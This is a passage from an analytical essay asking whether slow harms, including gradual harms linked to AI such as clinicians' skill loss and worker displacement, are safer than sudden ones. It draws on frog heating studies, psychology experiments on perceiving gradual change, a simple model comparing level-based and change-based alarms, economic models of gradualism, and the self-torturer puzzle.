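On this evidence, healthy frogs leave at ordinary heating rates if they can, but their behavior at the slowest rates is less certain. The bullfrog study's reported rates overlap with Heinzmann's, but at 0.17 °C a minute a frog would need over 90 minutes to warm from 20 °C to 35.9 °C, and no trial lasted longer than 68 minutes. The slowest readings therefore probably came from frogs that started warm or left early. The bullfrogs were also in a dry container, where they lost water as they warmed, while Heinzmann's and Fratscher's frogs sat in water. A fair repeat would put healthy frogs in still water with an easy way out, warm the water by less than 0.2 °C a minute, and count every frog that left. Nobody seems to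 have run such an experiment in modern times, so the old result remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

### A heat sensor that responds to speed

Work on fruit flies makes the old result more believable. Cohen (2016), in *Adapting to the Heat*, describes experiments that Craig Montell, Junjie Luo and Wei Shen ran on fly larvae at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The larvae writhed when the temperature rose quickly by 25 °F (about 14 °C). When it rose gradually, far fewer did, and those that reacted did so at a higher temperature.

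The researchers traced the difference to TRPA1, a heat-sensing protein in certain brain cells. Heat switches the protein on, and a feedback process switches it off. In rapid warming, heat switches the protein on faster than the feedback can switch it off, so the cells fire and the larva writhes. In slow warming, the two processes largely cancel out, so the same final temperature produces a weaker signal. Montell thinks frogs may have a similar mechanism, but his team did not test them.

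The fly results don't hold for all animals. Cleverson Lima and colleagues found the opposite pattern in leaf-cutting ants, which left a heated chamber at lower temperatures when it warmed more slowly. Among lizards, the heating rate affected a species that lets its body temperature follow its surroundings, but not one that actively regulates it. Slow warming can delay an animal's escape, hasten it or leave it unchanged, depending on the species and how its senses work.

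### What the frog can and cannot illustrate

To escape slowly warming surroundings, an animal must respond to how hot it is, not only to how fast the temperature is rising, and it needs a way out. Frogs in a critical thermal maximum test may detect the heat but have no way to escape, while the eight dried-out bullfrogs stayed where they were even though they could have left. Similarly, a hospital that compares the unaided detection rate of the endoscopist in the earlier example only with last month's can detect a sudden drop, but one that compares it with a fixed minimum could also catch a slow decline. Neither comparison helps if the hospital has no way to restore her skill.

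The frog's behaviour is also no evidence about human societies. A frog relies on its own nerves, whereas people can keep records, measure things they cannot feel and warn one another. But people can also disagree for years about whether a problem exists and who should pay to fix it. Heinzmann's findings about frogs, right or wrong, therefore cannot settle whether the boiling-frog view is true of people. In 2003 the legal scholar Eugene Volokh similarly defended the story as a useful metaphor whatever real frogs do, like the ostrich with its head in the sand.

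The tale is also misleading about sudden harm. A real frog dropped into boiling water would die, but in the story the shock saves it. Anyone who uses the story to argue that slow harms are worse than sudden ones assumes that people will survive a sudden harm and respond to it. The adaptation view starts from the objection that they may not get the chance.

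## How people notice and judge gradual change

People do not judge slow change reliably, even with eighty years of records on a single graph. Psychologists have found that people overlook some gradual changes and see others that never happened.

### One warming trend, two graphs

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about Townsville, a fictional town known for cold winters and skating on its lake. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw only whether the lake had frozen in each of those years. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected the town.

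The average rating was 6.6 in the temperature group and 7.5 in the lake group. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations (d = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). At that size, a randomly chosen member of the lake group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of the temperature group about 61% of the time. The lake group also thought the town's temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), although only the temperature group had seen any temperatures.

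The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 440 people. They found it again with 301 people after drawing a trend line through the temperatures to make the warming obvious. With records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 for freezing and 6.7 for temperature. The same team ran all these studies, so an independent replication would be useful.

Liu and colleagues think the lake graph creates an illusion of sudden change. They generated the data with a constant rate of change, but when they asked 392 people whether they saw a "changepoint", 73% of those shown a lake graph said yes, compared with 56% of those shown a temperature graph. People who saw a changepoint also rated the impact of climate change higher.

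To explain the illusion, the researchers built a model that looks for the year i in which the data jumped:

P(jump at i | data) ∝ P(data | jump at i) × P(jump at i).

The model assumes that the lake's probability of freezing changes in a single jump, and that the average temperature does too, with the same year-to-year variation before and after. It starts by treating every year as equally likely to be the year of the jump. When the researchers gave it gradually changing data, it concentrated its probability on a few years for the lakes and spread it more evenly for the temperatures. The model can treat a slow drift in temperature as ordinary variation, which it can't do with a yes-or-no record. When the researchers made it assume much less variation than there really was, it concentrated its probability on a few years for the temperatures too.

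The model they call optimal is optimal only for data that contain a jump. It can't assign any probability to gradual change, because its probabilities for the possible years of a jump must add up to 100%. Its peaks show where a jump would fit best, but a careful observer could look at the same graph and conclude that there was no jump.

The illusion seems to explain only part of the effect. The lake group gave higher ratings both among people who saw a changepoint (7.95 against 7.21) and among those who didn't (6.95 against 6.53). People who saw a changepoint gave ratings 0.7 to 1 point higher than those who didn't, but only 17 percentage points more people saw one in the lake graph. The illusion would therefore account for only 0.1 to 0.2 points of the total gap of nearly 0.8, unless the jumps people saw in the lake graphs also looked bigger.

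Crossing a threshold may in itself make a change seem larger. *Perceiving attitude change* found in six experiments that people think someone's opinion has shifted more when it goes from negative to positive than when it moves just as far but stays negative. A lake that stops freezing also crosses a threshold. Emotion plays some part too. When Liu and colleagues replaced "Froze" and "Did not freeze" with "Below 29 °F" and "Above 29 °F", ratings changed only where the trend was unclear.

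### Which group judged Townsville correctly?

If the temperature group underestimated the change, the experiment supports the boiling-frog view. But the lake group may instead have overestimated it, which would show that a suitable graph can make people worry too much. We can't tell which from the ratings, because there is no correct rating from 1 to 10 for how much climate change has affected a fictional town.

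The question about changepoints does have a correct answer, which is that there was none, but only 15% of the temperature group and 7% of the lake group gave it. The others said yes or were unsure. However, the researchers had defined a changepoint as any point with "a pronounced deviation from the typical pattern", so someone who noticed one very unusual winter could reasonably have said yes.

On the amount of warming, the lake group may have been right to give a higher rating. The graphs in each pair had the same correlation with time, but this doesn't mean that they depicted the same warming. Reducing temperatures to a yes-or-no record throws away information, which weakens the correlation. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter is colder than average, and temperatures vary in a bell-shaped way around the trend. The freezing record will then have only about 0.8 times the correlation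 of the temperatures behind it. One of the example graphs had a correlation of 0.47, which would imply a correlation in the underlying temperatures of roughly

0.47 / 0.8 = 0.59.

A person who saw this lake graph could reasonably infer a clearer warming trend than a person who saw a temperature graph with a correlation of 0.47.

This can't fully explain the result for the real lakes, where both graphs showed the same winters. But the researchers had picked the five lakes with the strongest trends in freezing, which favours lakes whose freezing records happen to look more dramatic than their temperature records.

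The lake group also had better information about what the town had lost. Everyone knew that Townsville was fond of skating, but only the lake group could see how often skating had become impossible. *Informing the Boiling Frog* traces its idea to Lake Carnegie in Princeton, which had failed to freeze for several years in a row. People there missed the skating, a loss that a graph of average temperatures would not have shown.

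The experiment shows that people judge a slow change to be more serious when it is presented so that it looks sudden. It doesn't show that people normally give slow changes too little weight. It also didn't include a town that had actually changed suddenly, so it couldn't directly compare slow and sudden harm.

### Unusual weather that people stop mentioning

To notice a slow change, people have to compare each day with what they remember. In a survey that Liu and colleagues mention, many Floridians could not detect five years of rising temperatures, and political affiliation and personal beliefs influenced people's sense of risk more than the temperatures did.

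In the study of weather posts described in the first section, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues measured how quickly people's standard for normal weather shifts. They used 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and compared the weather in each county and week with the local average for 1981–1990. Because some places and seasons had warmed since then and others had cooled, they could check whether the same unusual temperature drew fewer comments where it had recently been more common.

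In cold weather, a week 3 °C colder than the old average drew extra comments at first, but no longer did after more than five years of such weeks. Humid heat became unremarkable even faster, though this estimate is less precise. People seemed to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, and to give the most weight to the most recent of those years.

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* found that people commented less on unusual temperatures over time, but their mood did not recover even after five to ten years. The researchers therefore inferred normalization rather than adaptation. They measured mood only in posts that did not mention the weather, so that a drop in complaints about the cold could not make people look happier.

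This is good evidence of normalization because both measures come from the same population, in the same places and over the same years. A single measure could not have separated normalization from adaptation. It is weaker evidence that people stop caring, because people rarely mention what everybody already knows, and someone who no longer posts about the heat may still vote for a party that promises to address it. In an analysis they describe as preliminary, the researchers did find that belief in climate change was related to how warm a county was compared with its own recent past, which suggests that the moving standard affects opinions too.

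The fading also came from repetition, and the study doesn't show that the change had to be slow. The estimates are for the same 3 °C departure recurring year after year, which could begin suddenly. A sudden but lasting harm might therefore also become unremarkable within about five years. Unlike a gradual harm, it would attract attention at the start, and Moore and colleagues note that policy tends to advance during such short periods of public interest. They also suspect that floods, storms and wildfires are harder to get used to than average temperatures.

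### The same change at different speeds

In *How to subsidize contributions to public goods*, Offerman and van der Veen (2015) tested whether people respond less to a change when it is gradual. Participants decided how much money to keep and how much to pay into a common fund that benefited everyone. The experimenters subsidized the payments and raised the subsidy either quickly or very gradually. An intermediate subsidy had a modest effect in both groups. A substantial subsidy had a strong effect when it had been raised quickly but only a modest one when it had been raised gradually.

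This fits poorly with the adaptation view, which assumes that people use the extra time a slow change gives them. Here people responded less to a slow change than to a fast one, although the incentive ended up the same. But inattention may not have been the reason. What people pay into a common fund often depends on what they expect others to pay, and a sudden rise in the subsidy signals to everyone that it's time to pay more. People might notice every step of a gradual rise and still see no obvious time to change their habits. The subsidy was also a benefit, and people might watch a growing harm more closely.

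A better-known experiment, which seemed to show the effect for harmful behaviour, is no longer safe to rely on. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) had 76 people approve or reject estimates of the money in a jar. For one group, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped from $10 to $14, though the jar still held about $10. For the other group, they rose by 40 cents a round. The paper reports that in the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, people approved 24% of them after the jump and 52% after the gradual rise.

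In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He posted this on Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from. He had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original results. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. The paper is therefore not evidence for the boiling-frog view, although its design was well suited to the question.

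Studies conflict on whether people become dishonest gradually. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people cheated at twice the rate when the opportunities to cheat started small and grew. Jacobs's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* reports on four experiments by researchers who dispute the idea that people slide into corruption by small steps. None of these experiments tested whether people notice a gradual decline in someone else's behavior.

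### Reading noisy signals

Gradual harms are usually hard to see in noisy data, so people have to judge whether a few bad results mean anything. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied this kind of judgement using a task with correct answers. A computer drew ten balls, starting from an urn with mostly red balls. Before any draw, it could switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue balls. Participants knew how likely a switch was and how much the urns differed, and after each ball they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

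Suppose the first ball is blue. The odds that the computer has switched are

q / (1 − q) × d,

where q is the chance of a switch before each draw, and d is how many times likelier a blue ball is to come up from the blue urn than from the red one. If q is 2% and d is 1.5, the probability of a switch is about 3%. If q is 20% and d is 9, it is about 69%. The same blue ball means almost nothing in one setting and a great deal in the other.

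The 40 participants did not adjust enough to the setting. In the noisiest and most stable condition, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimates by 5.6 percentage points, but it raised them by 2.2. In the clearest and least stable condition, the typical increase should have been 23.1 points, but it was 11.6. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, because people concentrate on the signal and pay too little attention to the system that produced it. Across three experiments, participants underreacted most often when change was likely and the signals were clear, and overreacted most often when change was unlikely and the signals were noisy.

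People can therefore overreact and underreact in the same job. In the earlier example, before detection software arrives, the endoscopist's skill is stable and her monthly rates are noisy, so her hospital may overreact to one bad month. Once she relies on the software, a real decline becomes more likely, and the hospital should take the same bad month more seriously. If it reacts much as before, it will underreact. In the urn experiment, underreaction was more common overall, occurring in 11 of the 12 conditions of the first study.

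The switch between urns was abrupt, however. An older finding that Massey and Wu build on fits slow harms better. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky showed that people are impressed by how extreme the evidence is and neglect how much of it there is. Suppose a coin is biased 70% to one side, and you have to work out which. Four heads in five flips seem more convincing than 32 heads in 60, but the longer series is stronger evidence. What counts is the number of heads minus the number of tails, which is 3 in the short series and 4 in the long one, so the odds in favour of heads are

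(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 13 to 1 for the short series and (0.7 / 0.3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1 for the long one.

A slow harm typically produces many results that are each only slightly worse than expected. If people undervalue this kind of evidence, they will tend to recognize slow harms late, even when they have all the data.

In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) tested 12 environments and found that practice clearly helped in some and made virtually no difference in others, depending largely on how consistent the feedback was. In the 2005 experiment, the computer told participants after every trial whether and when the switch had happened, but hospitals and schools get no such feedback about a skill that may be fading.

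### Seeing decline too readily

People can be quick to accept that something is in decline once they see signs of it. Pacific Standard's *Negativity Can Be Pretty Human, Turns Out* describes ten studies that Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein published in 2017. In one, 239 people read about gradual changes in areas such as athletic performance. They said how many bad signs would convince them of a lasting decline, or how many good signs would convince them of a lasting improvement. People needed less evidence to accept a decline than an improvement, and the same pattern appeared in all ten studies.

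People may draw conclusions even sooner in practice. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) reports seven studies with over 2,000 participants. Some people predicted how much they would need to see before making up their minds, while others looked until they had done so. Those who looked stopped sooner than the predictions implied. Answers to hypothetical questions, like those in O'Brien and Klein's first study, may therefore overstate how patient people are.

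Being quicker to see decline than improvement can be reasonable. If missing a real decline does more harm than a false alarm, it makes sense to act on less evidence of decline. O'Brien and Klein gave people signs already labelled good or bad, but the first problem with a slow harm is that people may not recognize the signs. Someone can be slow to notice that an endoscopist is finding fewer adenomas and then, after hearing of two bad months, too quick to conclude that she has lost her skill.

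People can also think a problem persists because their definition of it has widened. In a 2018 paper in *Science*, David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked which ones were blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call some purple dots blue. Warning people about the effect, or paying them to stay consistent, did not prevent it. The same thing happened when participants judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. A committee that has rejected the worst proposals may therefore start rejecting harmless ones.

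This would lead people to underestimate progress against a harm that is shrinking. Gradual AI harms are assumed to be growing, though. In one of the dot experiments, people's idea of blue narrowed as blue dots became more common, which suggests that the effect also works in reverse. If the same applies to dependence on AI, people might count only the most extreme cases as dependence once milder ones became common. The research therefore supports either view, depending on whether the harm is growing or shrinking.

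"The illusion of moral decline" (Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert, *Nature*, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that large populations can see a decline that did not happen. In decades of surveys, Mastroianni and Gilbert found that people in at least 60 countries believed morality was declining, and that Americans had believed this for at least 70 years. Yet people's reports of their contemporaries' morality hardly changed over time. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the past seems better than it was because people hear mostly about bad behaviour in the present, while the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones.

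A defender of the boiling-frog view could reply that the answers stayed the same because people's standards fell. If everyone grew slightly less kind each year, people might still rate their neighbours as about as kind as normal. This objection is weaker for questions about concrete experiences, such as whether others treated the respondent with respect the day before. It also doesn't fit a 2022 meta-analysis of laboratory games, which found that cooperation between American strangers rose slightly between 1956 and 2017. On the whole, the evidence suggests that moral decline is an illusion, but it is easier to rule out a large decline than a small one.

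These findings limit what a shifting baseline can explain. People constantly complain of long-term decline, which they would rarely do if they always judged the present by the recent past. One possible explanation is that people forget ordinary conditions, such as what a typical February was like, but remember a general story about the past. Both could happen with gradual AI harms. People might not notice that they write worse than they did two years ago, yet firmly believe that technology is making everyone stupid, and they would have little evidence for that belief even if it were true.

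People can also overlook slow correction. *Losing Sight of Piecemeal Progress* reports 14 experiments in which 10,556 participants judged people or organizations that were gradually improving their bad behaviour. Participants tended to dismiss any improvement that fell short of complete reform, treating better and worse offenders alike. They thought stopping short showed a lack of serious intent. Adaptation usually happens in partial steps, so the public may undervalue it for much the same reason that it overlooks gradual harm.

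### Predicting one's own adjustment

Research suggests that people often underestimate how much they will adjust to bad events. In a 1998 paper, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked young professors how happy they would be in the years after being granted or denied tenure, a permanent academic post. The professors expected a denial to hurt for years, but former colleagues who had been denied tenure were about as happy as those who had received it. A 2005 study led by Jason Riis found that kidney patients on dialysis were in about as good a mood as healthy people, who had imagined that life on dialysis would be much worse.

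Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of this error comes from how the questions are worded. People asked how they will feel if something bad happens may describe how they will feel while thinking about it, and researchers then compare this with how others feel in general. Gilbert and his co-author Timothy Wilson replied that the error remains when the questions match. People also do not always recover, and long-running surveys have found lasting drops in life satisfaction after severe disability and after unemployment.

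Most of the events in this research are sudden. If people exaggerate how badly a sudden loss will affect them, their concern about sudden harms could be too high and their concern about slow harms about right. An experiment that found less worry about the slow version of a harm would not show whether people worry too little about the slow version or too much about the sudden one.

People can also feel better while the damage remains. The dialysis patients were in a good mood even though their kidneys had not recovered. Emotional recovery is full adaptation when the harm is mainly distress, because it reduces that harm. But a clinician who loses a skill may become content without it while patients continue to suffer the consequences, which is normalization as defined here.

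### Whether anyone measured expected adaptation

Like the polls on AI, these studies did not ask people whether they expected society to correct a slow harm. Liu and colleagues asked how much climate change had affected Townsville, but not whether the town would cope, for instance by building an indoor rink. A participant who gave a low rating might have missed the trend, or might have thought losing the ice mattered little because people would find other things to do in winter. Moore and colleagues looked for adaptation that had already happened. The studies of tenure and dialysis come closest because they compare how people predicted they would adjust with how they did, but they concern individuals' feelings, not what institutions do.

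O'Brien (2024) proposes that people's threshold for perceiving a change depends both on the evidence for it and on whether responding would be worthwhile. The theory concerns a person's own response, and nobody seems to have tested it on harms that others might correct. If it extends to such harms, someone who trusts a hospital to maintain its doctors' skills would need more evidence than a worried patient before deciding that those skills had declined. People could then be slow to react partly because they reasonably expect adaptation.

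## When slow change is safer and when it is not

A slow harm gives people more time to respond, but they use that time only if something alerts them. Slower harms are safer if people are alerted when the harm reaches a certain level. But if people are alerted only when the harm has grown by a certain amount within their memory, it can grow too slowly for anyone to notice.

### A model with two alarms

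Suppose a harm starts at zero and grows by r units a year. If nobody responds, it reaches 100 units, as in the invented example in the first section. Correction takes L years after the alarm sounds, and the harm keeps growing at the same rate until the correction is complete. The harm becomes irreversible once it reaches T units.

A level alarm sounds when the harm reaches D units, however long that took. The fixed minimum for detection rates mentioned earlier is one. The detection lag is then D/r years and the correction lag is L years. The harm grows by another rL units during the correction, so it peaks at

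D + rL.

With D = 10, L = 5 and T = 30, the peak is 10 + 5r, which stays below 30 if the harm grows by less than 4 units a year. Below that rate, slower growth always lowers the peak.

A change alarm sounds only when the harm has risen by θ units within the last w years. A hospital that compares its doctors only with how they did a few years ago has this kind of alarm. A harm that grows by r units a year can rise by at most rw units in w years, so the alarm never sounds if r is below θ/w. At higher speeds, it sounds when the harm reaches θ, and the peak is θ + rL. With θ = 9, w = 3 and L = 5, nobody notices a harm that grows by less than 3 units a year. Above that speed, the peak is 9 + 5r, which stays below 30 only if r is below 4.2, so the change alarm is safe only for harms that grow by between 3 and 4.2 units a year.

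| Growth (units a year) | With the level alarm | With the change alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sounds in year 10, harm peaks at 15 | Never sounds, harm passes 30 in year 30 |
| 2 | Sounds in year 5, harm peaks at 20 | Never sounds, harm passes 30 in year 15 |
| 3 | Sounds in year 3.3, harm peaks at 25 | Sounds in year 3, harm peaks at 24 |
| 4 | Sounds in year 2.5, harm just reaches 30 | Sounds in year 2.25, harm peaks at 29 |
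| 5 | Sounds in year 2, harm passes 30 in year 6 | Sounds in year 1.8, harm passes 30 in year 6 |

With the change alarm, slowing a harm down can turn a manageable problem into a disaster. A harm that grows by 3 units a year peaks at 24, but one that grows by 2.9 passes the point of no return after about ten years without anyone noticing.

The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1991) described a similar failure in a newspaper column. She argued that people act when they see a gap between their goal and the present state, but that the gap can also close because the goal slips. A federal deficit of $100 billion would once have shamed an American administration, she wrote, but one of over $300 billion now hardly drew comment. The dollar figures exaggerate the drift, because prices and the economy had also grown. The Systems Thinker calls this pattern of slipping goals the "boiled frog"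 syndrome. Meadows's remedy was to "hold goals absolute", which in the model means replacing a change alarm with a level alarm.

Better memory has the same effect. If people compared the present with nine years ago instead of three, the change alarm would detect any harm that grew by at least 1 unit a year. With permanent records, it would detect every harm that reached 9 units and so become a level alarm. The weather posts described earlier suggest that unaided memory may be much shorter.

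However, not everyone needs a level alarm. Suppose most people notice only fast changes, but a few specialists watch the level and others act on their warnings. The correction then starts as soon as either alarm sounds, and the harm in the example stays below 30 at every speed under 4.2. The adaptation view's claim that most people can safely ignore most slow harms depends on this arrangement.

### When slowness buys less time than it seems

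The model assumes that correction always takes five years, but people may put off work on a slow problem because it never seems urgent. If correction takes 10/r years, it takes 5 years for a harm that grows by 2 units a year and 10 years for one that grows by 1. The harm then grows by another 10 units during the correction, whatever its speed. With the level alarm, it peaks at 20, and slower growth no longer lowers that peak.

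A slow harm may also speed up. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms combine people and machines, finds that steady progress in AI can displace workers gradually or suddenly. Workers are displaced gradually if firms do best with a mixture of people and machines. If mixtures do worse than all-human or all-machine production, firms can replace everyone at once when machines become cheap enough. In some settings, unemployment might first rise gradually and then spike.

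Suppose the harm in the example grows by 2 units a year for five years and by 5 units a year after that. The level alarm sounds in year 5 and the change alarm in year 6, but the harm passes 30 in year 9, before a correction prompted by either alarm is complete. Someone who judged the danger by the first five years would have thought the level alarm was enough.

A lower peak doesn't always mean less suffering either. If the harm disappears as soon as the correction is complete, the total suffered until then, in units of harm multiplied by years, is

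(D + rL)² / 2r.

With the level alarm, this is 112.5 at 1 unit a year, 100 at 2 and 112.5 at 4. At half a unit a year it is about 156, because the harm takes 20 years to reach the level that sets off the alarm. The slowest harm is the least likely to become irreversible, but people live with it the longest. Specialists could shorten that time by measuring more carefully, so that the alarm goes off at a lower level.

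### Slow shocks to workers

Economists have studied what slowness is worth when people know that a harm is happening. In Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, the harm is a fall in wages for workers whose jobs a new technology or cheaper imports can replace. These workers move to other jobs at a constant rate α, so the share still in the old jobs after t years is

e^(−αt).

A slower shock does less damage because more people have left the affected jobs by the time wages there are lowest.

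Using earlier studies of American workers, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that α, the rate at which workers leave affected jobs, was 2.7% a year for routine jobs exposed to automation and 1.8% for jobs exposed to Chinese imports. At these rates, it would take about 26 and 39 years for half the workers to leave. Most affected workers can therefore leave in time only if the change is spread over decades.

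One study estimates that automation cost workers in routine jobs the equivalent of 1% to 3% of their welfare. A tax of 7.5% to 10% on automation technology from 1985 to 1995, followed by a gradual phase-out, would have prevented this loss. Colombia's tariff cut of 37.5% within two years from 1990 was also too fast, according to the same study. In its model, the best policy would have kept tariffs at a quarter of their original level ten years later. The rapid cut would have made sense only if workers changed jobs at a rate of about 20% a year, but the evidence suggested 3%.

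This supports the adaptation view's claim that slow changes can do less damage, but Lehr and Restrepo don't conclude that technology should improve more slowly. A small tax on automation protects displaced workers, reduces production only slightly and raises revenue that the government can redistribute. Slower technological progress also protects these workers, but everyone loses the extra output and the government gains no revenue. For both automation and Chinese imports, Lehr and Restrepo found no overall benefit from slower progress, even without a tax.

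The workers in the model also have advantages that the victims of a gradual harm may lack. They can see their wages fall, and there is no point of no return, because everyone is better off in the long run. In some cases, the best reform in the model keeps a tariff for a while and removes it later, which in effect announces the change in advance and gives people time to save money and prepare to change jobs. Slowness helps these workers because they know what is coming. People who rely on a change alarm may have time to prepare but not know that they need to.

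### Learning about a danger by waiting

Slow adoption of a technology can also give people time to find out whether it is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch, sector by sector, to a more productive technology that may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some sectors can't switch back. One of the paper's examples is a possible gradual AI harm. Once schools have adopted large language models, it may be impossible to remove them even if they clearly damage learning.

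In the model, each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. If the initial probability of a disaster is μ₀, and an existing danger shows itself at rate λ, then after t quiet years the probability falls to

μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of disaster and assume that a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to appear on average (λ = 0.05). The probability then falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. It is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence in its safety grows. In their illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The long-run benefits are also so large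 that a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

The argument holds only if someone is looking for the kind of harm that might occur and would notice it. Suppose half of the initial 20% probability comes from gradual harms that nobody would notice. After 20 quiet years, the probability of a disaster is still about 15%, and it never falls below 11% however long people wait. A government that expected every danger to become obvious would grow too confident and adopt the technology too quickly.

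Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. They argue that people can recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread. But if people learn about a danger mainly through use, slow adoption delays its discovery. In *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025) analyse the tradeoff between acting now to produce information sooner and waiting so that people can use that information before they commit.

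Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning, since some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up a technology by each date and which regulators adjust as they learn more. They prove that, in their model, this policy gives the best guarantee against the worst case, even if the company knows more than the regulator and doesn't bear all the harm it causes. They add that going slowly allows time to pass laws or develop safety measures. But regulators can adjust the cap only in response to harms they can detect, so someone would still have to measure the level of a gradual harm.

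### Speed-induced and level-induced tipping

Scientists who study the climate distinguish between dangers that come from the speed of a change and dangers that come from its size. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, describe three ways in which a system can tip out of a stable state:

- Conditions pass a level at which the stable state disappears or stops being stable (bifurcation-induced tipping).
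- The stable state survives but moves faster than the system can follow (rate-induced tipping).
- Random fluctuations push the system out of its stable state (noise-induced tipping).

Slowing a change mostly postpones tipping if conditions are heading past a critical level, but it can prevent tipping altogether if the danger comes from speed, however far conditions eventually move. In the simplest model of speed-driven tipping, a system lags behind its moving stable state by the speed of change multiplied by the system's response time, and it tips if this lag exceeds a fixed distance.

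The model with the level alarm has the same form. The harm grows by rL units during the correction, and the room left after the alarm is T − D, or 20 units. With a response time of 5 years, the critical speed is 20/5 = 4 units a year. Below 3 units a year, the change alarm produces something closer to level-induced tipping, because the harm eventually passes 30 at any speed. Random events also make slow change less safe, because a system that spends longer near the edge has more chances of being pushed over it.

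Ashwin and colleagues also show that a simple model can overestimate the safe speed. In one of their examples, the pull back towards the stable state weakens as the system falls behind, and a calculation that ignores this gives a critical speed four times too high. Correction could also weaken if a harm damages people's ability to correct it, as when a declining skill leaves fewer people who can teach it. The level alarm in the example would then be safe only up to some speed below 4.

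### The self-torturer

People can also see a slow harm clearly and still let it grow too large. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1993, reissued online in 2012), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. At 1,000, though, he would be in so much pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to have the device switched off.

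Each step seems worth taking, because he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. Yet if he takes every step, he ends up at a setting he would never have agreed to. He would refuse $10 million to jump straight from 0 to 1,000, so he gives the same harm less weight when it arrives in small steps. The boiling-frog view attributes this mistake to people, but forgetting doesn't cause it here. He can try out other settings every week and compare them, so he knows exactly how bad 1,000 is. A level alarm at setting 300 wouldn't stop him if he reasoned each time that one more step would make no difference.

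The same thing can happen to a group. *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005) argues that even a completely united community could ruin its environment through steps with negligible effects. On this account, the damage doesn't require the conflicting interests that people often use to explain pollution, where a polluter gains while others bear most of the harm. Likewise, a hospital could keep cancelling its next day of unaided practice because one day makes no difference to anyone's skill, even if all its doctors wanted to preserve that skill.

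Quinn's solution, and the most common one, is to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. The exact point may be somewhat arbitrary. Elson (2026) applies this to global warming in *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* and argues that countries should stick to their agreed limit even though it could have been slightly higher or lower.

Philosophers disagree about why it is rational to stop. If the man plans to stop at 300, he will still prefer 301 when he gets there. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* points out that the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's goals forbids giving up something one prefers, all things considered. Quinn answered that a reasonable plan remains binding if it correctly anticipated all the facts. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this can't explain what is wrong with someone who never made a plan and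 went on to 1,000. White thinks we should judge him by the plans he could reasonably have made at the start, whether or not he made one. Tenenbaum and Raffman think the mistake lies in the whole series of choices. They argue that no single step ruins his chance of a fairly painless life, but he still fails to do what such a life requires. This disagreement doesn't undermine the practical advice to set a limit early, which White accepts as reasonable.

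One could also deny that every step is worth taking. If the whole series does him at least $10 million worth of damage, the average step does at least $10,000 worth, even if he can't feel it. At least some steps are then not worth taking, and his mistake is to treat a difference he can't feel as no difference. White rejects this reading because it removes the puzzle, but the reading suggests another remedy. A hospital could count each month without unaided practice as causing a share of the skill loss its doctors would eventually suffer.

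The puzzle shows that well-informed people could gradually bring about a disaster, but not that they usually do. It also depends on the rule that the man may never turn the dial back. A company that gives AI one task too many can often take that task back, as long as someone still knows how to do it. When a change can be reversed like this, going slightly too far is a small mistake unless the point of no return is close.

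### What each view needs to be true

The model gives one reason for the invented odds of correction in the first section. At 2 units a year, the harm peaks at 20 if somebody watches its level and others act on the warning, and otherwise it passes the point of no return and reaches 100. If p is the probability that people watch and act, the expected residual harm, leaving aside what people suffer along the way, is

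20p + 100(1 − p).

When p is 0.7, this gives the 44 units in the earlier example. If p were 1, people would be justified in worrying only 20% as much about the slow harm as about a sudden one that did all 100 units of damage. If p were 0, slowness would be no reason to worry less.

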